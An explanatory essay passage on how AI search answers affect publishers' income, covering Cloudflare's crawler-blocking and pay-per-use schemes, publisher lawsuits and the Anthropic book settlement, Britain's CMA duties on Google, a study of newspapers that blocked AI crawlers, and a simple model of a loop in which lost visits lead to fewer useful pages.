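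Cloudflare itself now calls crawling a crude measure of value. Conroy points out in *Making AI search smarter* that a crawler might fetch a page once for use in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly without it being used in any. Well-behaved crawlers make more than half of their visits to pages that have not changed since the last visit, so a site could be paid many times for the same text.

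Charging also works only if the site can block crawlers that don't pay. Crawlers can ignore the robots.txt file, and Zhao and Berman cite evidence that some AI crawlers rarely check it. Cloudflare can block a crawler outright, but Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks it risks losing its place in Google's search results.

### The Googlebot block that Cloudflare dropped

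In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would treat crawlers with several purposes according to the strictest rule that applied to any of those purposes (Lee and Becker, 2026, *Your site, your rules*). It would therefore block Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot on sites whose owners had chosen to block AI training. For sites new to Cloudflare, it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements.

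Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that Cloudflare dropped the planned Googlebot block before it took effect and instead introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training on 15 September. This setting adds a no-training request to the site's robots.txt file and lets the three companies' crawlers in for search. It still blocks crawlers used only for training, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites had been blocking AI training, and Cloudflare converted those blocks into the new request. Owners can still shut out Googlebot, but only by choosing a stricter setting that also removes their sites from search results.

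The effect of the softer setting depends on what the three companies do with a page after fetching it. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour requests not to train on a page. Microsoft plans to support the new rule from early 2027. A no-training request doesn't restore the visits publishers lose to AI Overviews, though, because Google writes the overviews from pages it retrieves for search.

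### Paying when an answer uses a page

Cloudflare is now testing payment for use instead of payment per crawl. One partner, the AI search company Ceramic.ai, plans to pay site owners each time their content appears in its search results. Another, You.com, is trying a system in which AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as needed. Conroy calls the scheme an experiment and gives no rates.

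Payment for use comes closer to rewarding usefulness than payment per crawl, since a page that nobody needs earns nothing. But what publishers earn still depends on the system that picks the pages, just as income from visits depends on Google's ranking. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, machine-written pages assembled from Google's top results ended up with most of the citations, so under payment for use they would also have received most of the money.

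Copying creates another problem. Suppose an answer about weeds earns half a cent, and the AI company splits it equally among the pages that support the answer. If the groundskeeper's page is the only one, he gets all of it. If the operator rewords his advice on three pages, the operator gets three-quarters without adding anything to the answer. With nine copies, the operator would get 90%.

An AI company could prevent this by grouping pages that make the same point and paying only the earliest, or by capping the payment to any one owner. Both rules are hard to enforce because reworded pages can get past software that looks for duplicates, the date on a page may be false, and the operator can register several sites under different names.

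The reporting that comes with these schemes could also help the operator. Ceramic's participants will see which queries lead to their pages and how high the pages rank. The groundskeeper could use this to find out what gardeners want to know, but the operator could also use it to choose the next hundred phrases.

### Lawsuits and settlements

Publishers who don't get a satisfactory offer can sue, and several have sued some AI companies while licensing their work to others. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and licensed its work to Amazon. Axios notes that News Corp has a deal with OpenAI but sued Perplexity, while *The Atlantic*, Condé Nast and Politico, which all have commercial deals with OpenAI, are suing the AI company Cohere. Briefly's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* lists two more cases from late 2025. In September, Penske Media sued Google over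 its AI summaries, the first such challenge from a major US publisher. In December, the *Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* sued Perplexity for copyright infringement.

These cases raise two questions. The first is whether a company may copy articles to train a model without permission, which American courts decide under fair use. The second is whether it may answer a question with a summary so that the reader doesn't need to visit the page. The second question matters more for the income discussed here, because a summary can replace a visit even if the model never trained on the page.

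The largest known settlement mostly concerns a third question, how the company got its copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping the pirated copies was not. Reading a public web page is different from downloading pirated books, so website owners can't assume they would win a similar sum.

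A settlement of this kind pays for work that already exists, so it neither rewards spam nor gives anyone a regular income for keeping a page up to date. It can still change what AI companies will offer, because a licence looks cheaper than a lawsuit they might lose.

### Britain's order to Google

The British rules go furthest in separating ordinary search from AI answers. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a set of duties on Google that last until October 2030. They cover AI answers shown to people in the United Kingdom. According to the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, Google must:

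- let publishers withhold their pages from both the training of its AI and the answers it writes from retrieved pages
- take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach the source
- give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features
- not punish publishers who opt out, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary results.

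Most of these duties came into force on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages because, PPC Land reports, it told the CMA it needed nine months to build those controls. Google must also report regularly on how it complies.

The order doesn't require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects it to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating deals, but it will do so only if Google can't easily replace the content they withhold. Suppose five sites give the date when the Suez Canal opened. If one opts out, Google can still write its overview from the other four. The site that opted out loses its link in the overview, and the overview still takes clicks from its ordinary listing. All five would have to opt out together to get those clicks back.

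A site with information that nobody else has is in a better position. Google is not allowed to get around an opt-out by obtaining the same content from another source, but it's less clear that this rule would stop Google from using the operator's reworded version of the groundskeeper's advice.

Before an opt-out from Google's AI Overviews was available, researchers Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London argued that it wouldn't protect publishers' business models, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*. Davies is a former Google software engineer.

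### What Google's opt-out may cost

Google began acting on opt-outs on 17 June 2026, and in July the switch started to appear on accounts outside Britain. It applies to a whole site for now. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles.

Opting out may also remove news sites from Top Stories, a row of news links in Google's results that is not an AI feature. NewzDash, a company that sells tracking data to publishers, found that Google put the row inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of the American results with Top Stories that it tracked, and 17.5% of the British ones. Search Engine Journal's *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* explains that this row replaces the usual one, so a site that opts out could lose its place there. NewzDash's founder thinks this is likely, but Google had not confirmed it, and NewzDash published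 no sample sizes.

Publishers have also had to decide whether to stay in Google's AI features without knowing how many visits those features send them. Google's first reports showed how often a site appeared in the features but not how often anyone clicked. The CMA's guidance says that Google should supply clicks and click rates too. With that data, a publisher could compare the visits it gets from the AI features with those it gains from its ordinary listings after leaving the features.

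The European Commission is examining the same problem under competition law. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in search. The Commission is investigating Google's spam policy separately.

### Newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

Blocking AI crawlers could itself reduce a publisher's readership. Zhao and Berman tested this on 30 large newspaper sites. They used old copies of the sites' robots.txt files to find the month each site first blocked a crawler for OpenAI's GPT models, which about 80% did at some point. They then compared each newspaper that had blocked a crawler with others that would only do so later, as the household studies did with people who adopted chatbots.

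After sites blocked bots, their total visits fell 23% relative to the comparison newspapers, according to Similarweb's estimates. Those estimates can include visits by bots, which would fall when a site blocks them. Zhao and Berman therefore repeated the analysis with Comscore's records of American households and found that visits by people fell 14%. This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 2% to 24%.

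The newspapers chose when to block, so something else may have caused the fall. A newspaper might have introduced a paywall in the same month, or blocked because its managers already expected to lose readers. Zhao and Berman found no sign that the two groups were diverging beforehand, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. The comparison also gets weaker over time, because fewer newspapers still haven't blocked.

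It is also hard to see how blocking could have driven away 14% of a site's readers. The obvious way is through lost links in chatbots' answers, but those links brought in too few readers to explain the drop. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' referrals even in 2025, the year after Zhao and Berman's household records end.

Results for other sites add to the doubt. When Zhao and Berman extended the study to 500 news sites, the largest lost about 9% of their human visits after blocking crawlers, but medium-sized sites gained about 60%. Blocking could plausibly help a site a little if chatbots could no longer answer from its articles, but a 60% gain is much more likely to reflect something else happening at those sites. The study therefore gives publishers a reason to test a block before committing to it, but not a reliable estimate of how many visits they would lose.

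### When lost income leads to worse answers

Many publishers fear a loop in which AI answers reduce visits to their sites, the lost income leads to less new writing, and the answers then get worse because they have less to draw on. Economists have started to model parts of this loop. Zhao and Berman cite work by Gans (2024) and by Yang and Zhang (2024) on copyright and bargaining. In Yang and Zhang's model, where the amount of new work and the quality of AI depend on each other, letting developers train without paying creators benefits everyone when training data are plentiful but can hurt both creators and consumers when data are scarce.

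A simpler model, with hypothetical numbers, shows when the loop would stop. Suppose 1,000 people could each maintain a useful page about lawns. The first would need $1 a year to cover the work, the second $2, and so on up to $1,000. Visits to these pages bring in $250,000 a year, split equally among the pages, and people maintain a page only if their share covers their costs.

If N people keep a page, each earns 250,000/N dollars, and the most expensive page costs N dollars to maintain. The number settles where the two are equal:

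N² = 250,000, so N = 500.

Each page then earns $500, and the groundskeeper, whose costs are $400, stays. Suppose AI answers remove 40% of the visits, leaving $150,000 in total revenue. N falls to the square root of 150,000, or about 387, and each page earns $387, so the groundskeeper quits. But the number of pages falls by only 23%, because the publishers who remain pick up the readers of those who left.

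So far there is no feedback loop, because the loss of pages has not reduced anyone's interest in lawns. Suppose it does, because both the answers and the search results get worse and people stop asking. If total income falls in proportion to the number of pages, the number drops by less each round, from 500 to 387, then 341, 320 and 310, and settles at 300.

The result depends on how strongly income reacts to the loss of pages. If a 1% fall in the number of pages reduces total income by e%, the share of pages that survives the 40% cut is

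0.6^(1/(2 − e)), as long as e is less than 2.

| Fall in total income for each 1% fall in pages | Useful pages left, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 387 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 1.5% | 180 |
| 2% or more | none |

The loop stops by itself in the first three cases. When e is below 1, income per page rises as writers leave, so those who remain have more reason to stay. When e is between 1 and 2, income per page falls, but the remaining writers can manage on less. When e is 2 or above, each departure reduces the others' income so much that eventually everyone leaves. The limit of 2 comes from the assumption about costs. If many writers had nearly the same costs, a small loss of income would drive out more of them, and the limit would be closer to 1.

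Bad answers could also stop the loop sooner by sending people back to websites. In the second row of the table, if the 40% cut in visits shrinks in proportion to the number of pages because AI answers become less useful, 357 pages survive instead of 300. But this requires readers to notice that the answers have got worse. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were no more likely to visit an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong.

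The other stabilising force is that when writers leave, their readers move to the remaining pages. Spam weakens this force because some of those readers end up on spam pages. Suppose people keep asking as much as before, as in the earlier version, but there are also 500 spam pages that cost a dollar each and get as many visits per page as the useful ones. If total income starts at $500,000, each page again earns $500. After a 40% cut in total income, only 352 useful pages remain, compared with 387 without spam. All the spam pages stay, so their share rises from 50% to 59%.

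There is little sign of the loop at large newspapers so far. Zhao and Berman found that visits to them fell by 13% relative to large retail sites after August 2024. But editorial jobs made up a growing share of the publishers' job advertisements, and the researchers found no sign that publishers were using AI to produce more text. The newspapers instead added interactive elements and advertising technology to their pages. Components for advertising and ad targeting rose by 50% relative to retail sites. If publishers respond to lost visits by showing their remaining readers more advertising, they may give people a new reason to ask a chatbot.

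Smaller sites have less room to adjust and rarely get licence deals. UCLA Anderson Review cites a Bloomberg report that at least three of the businesses Google invited to a meeting for website creators in October 2024 have since shut down. A few cases can't show how common such closures are, and some small businesses close every year anyway.

In the model, who receives the money matters as much as how much there is. Suppose AI companies paid back half of the income lost to the 40% cut. If they divided it among pages in proportion to visits, 400 useful pages would survive in the second row of the table instead of 300, and the groundskeeper would just cover his $400. The number would still fall to about 300 if the same sum went to one large publisher for its archive, because the groundskeeper and the other publishers would get none of it.
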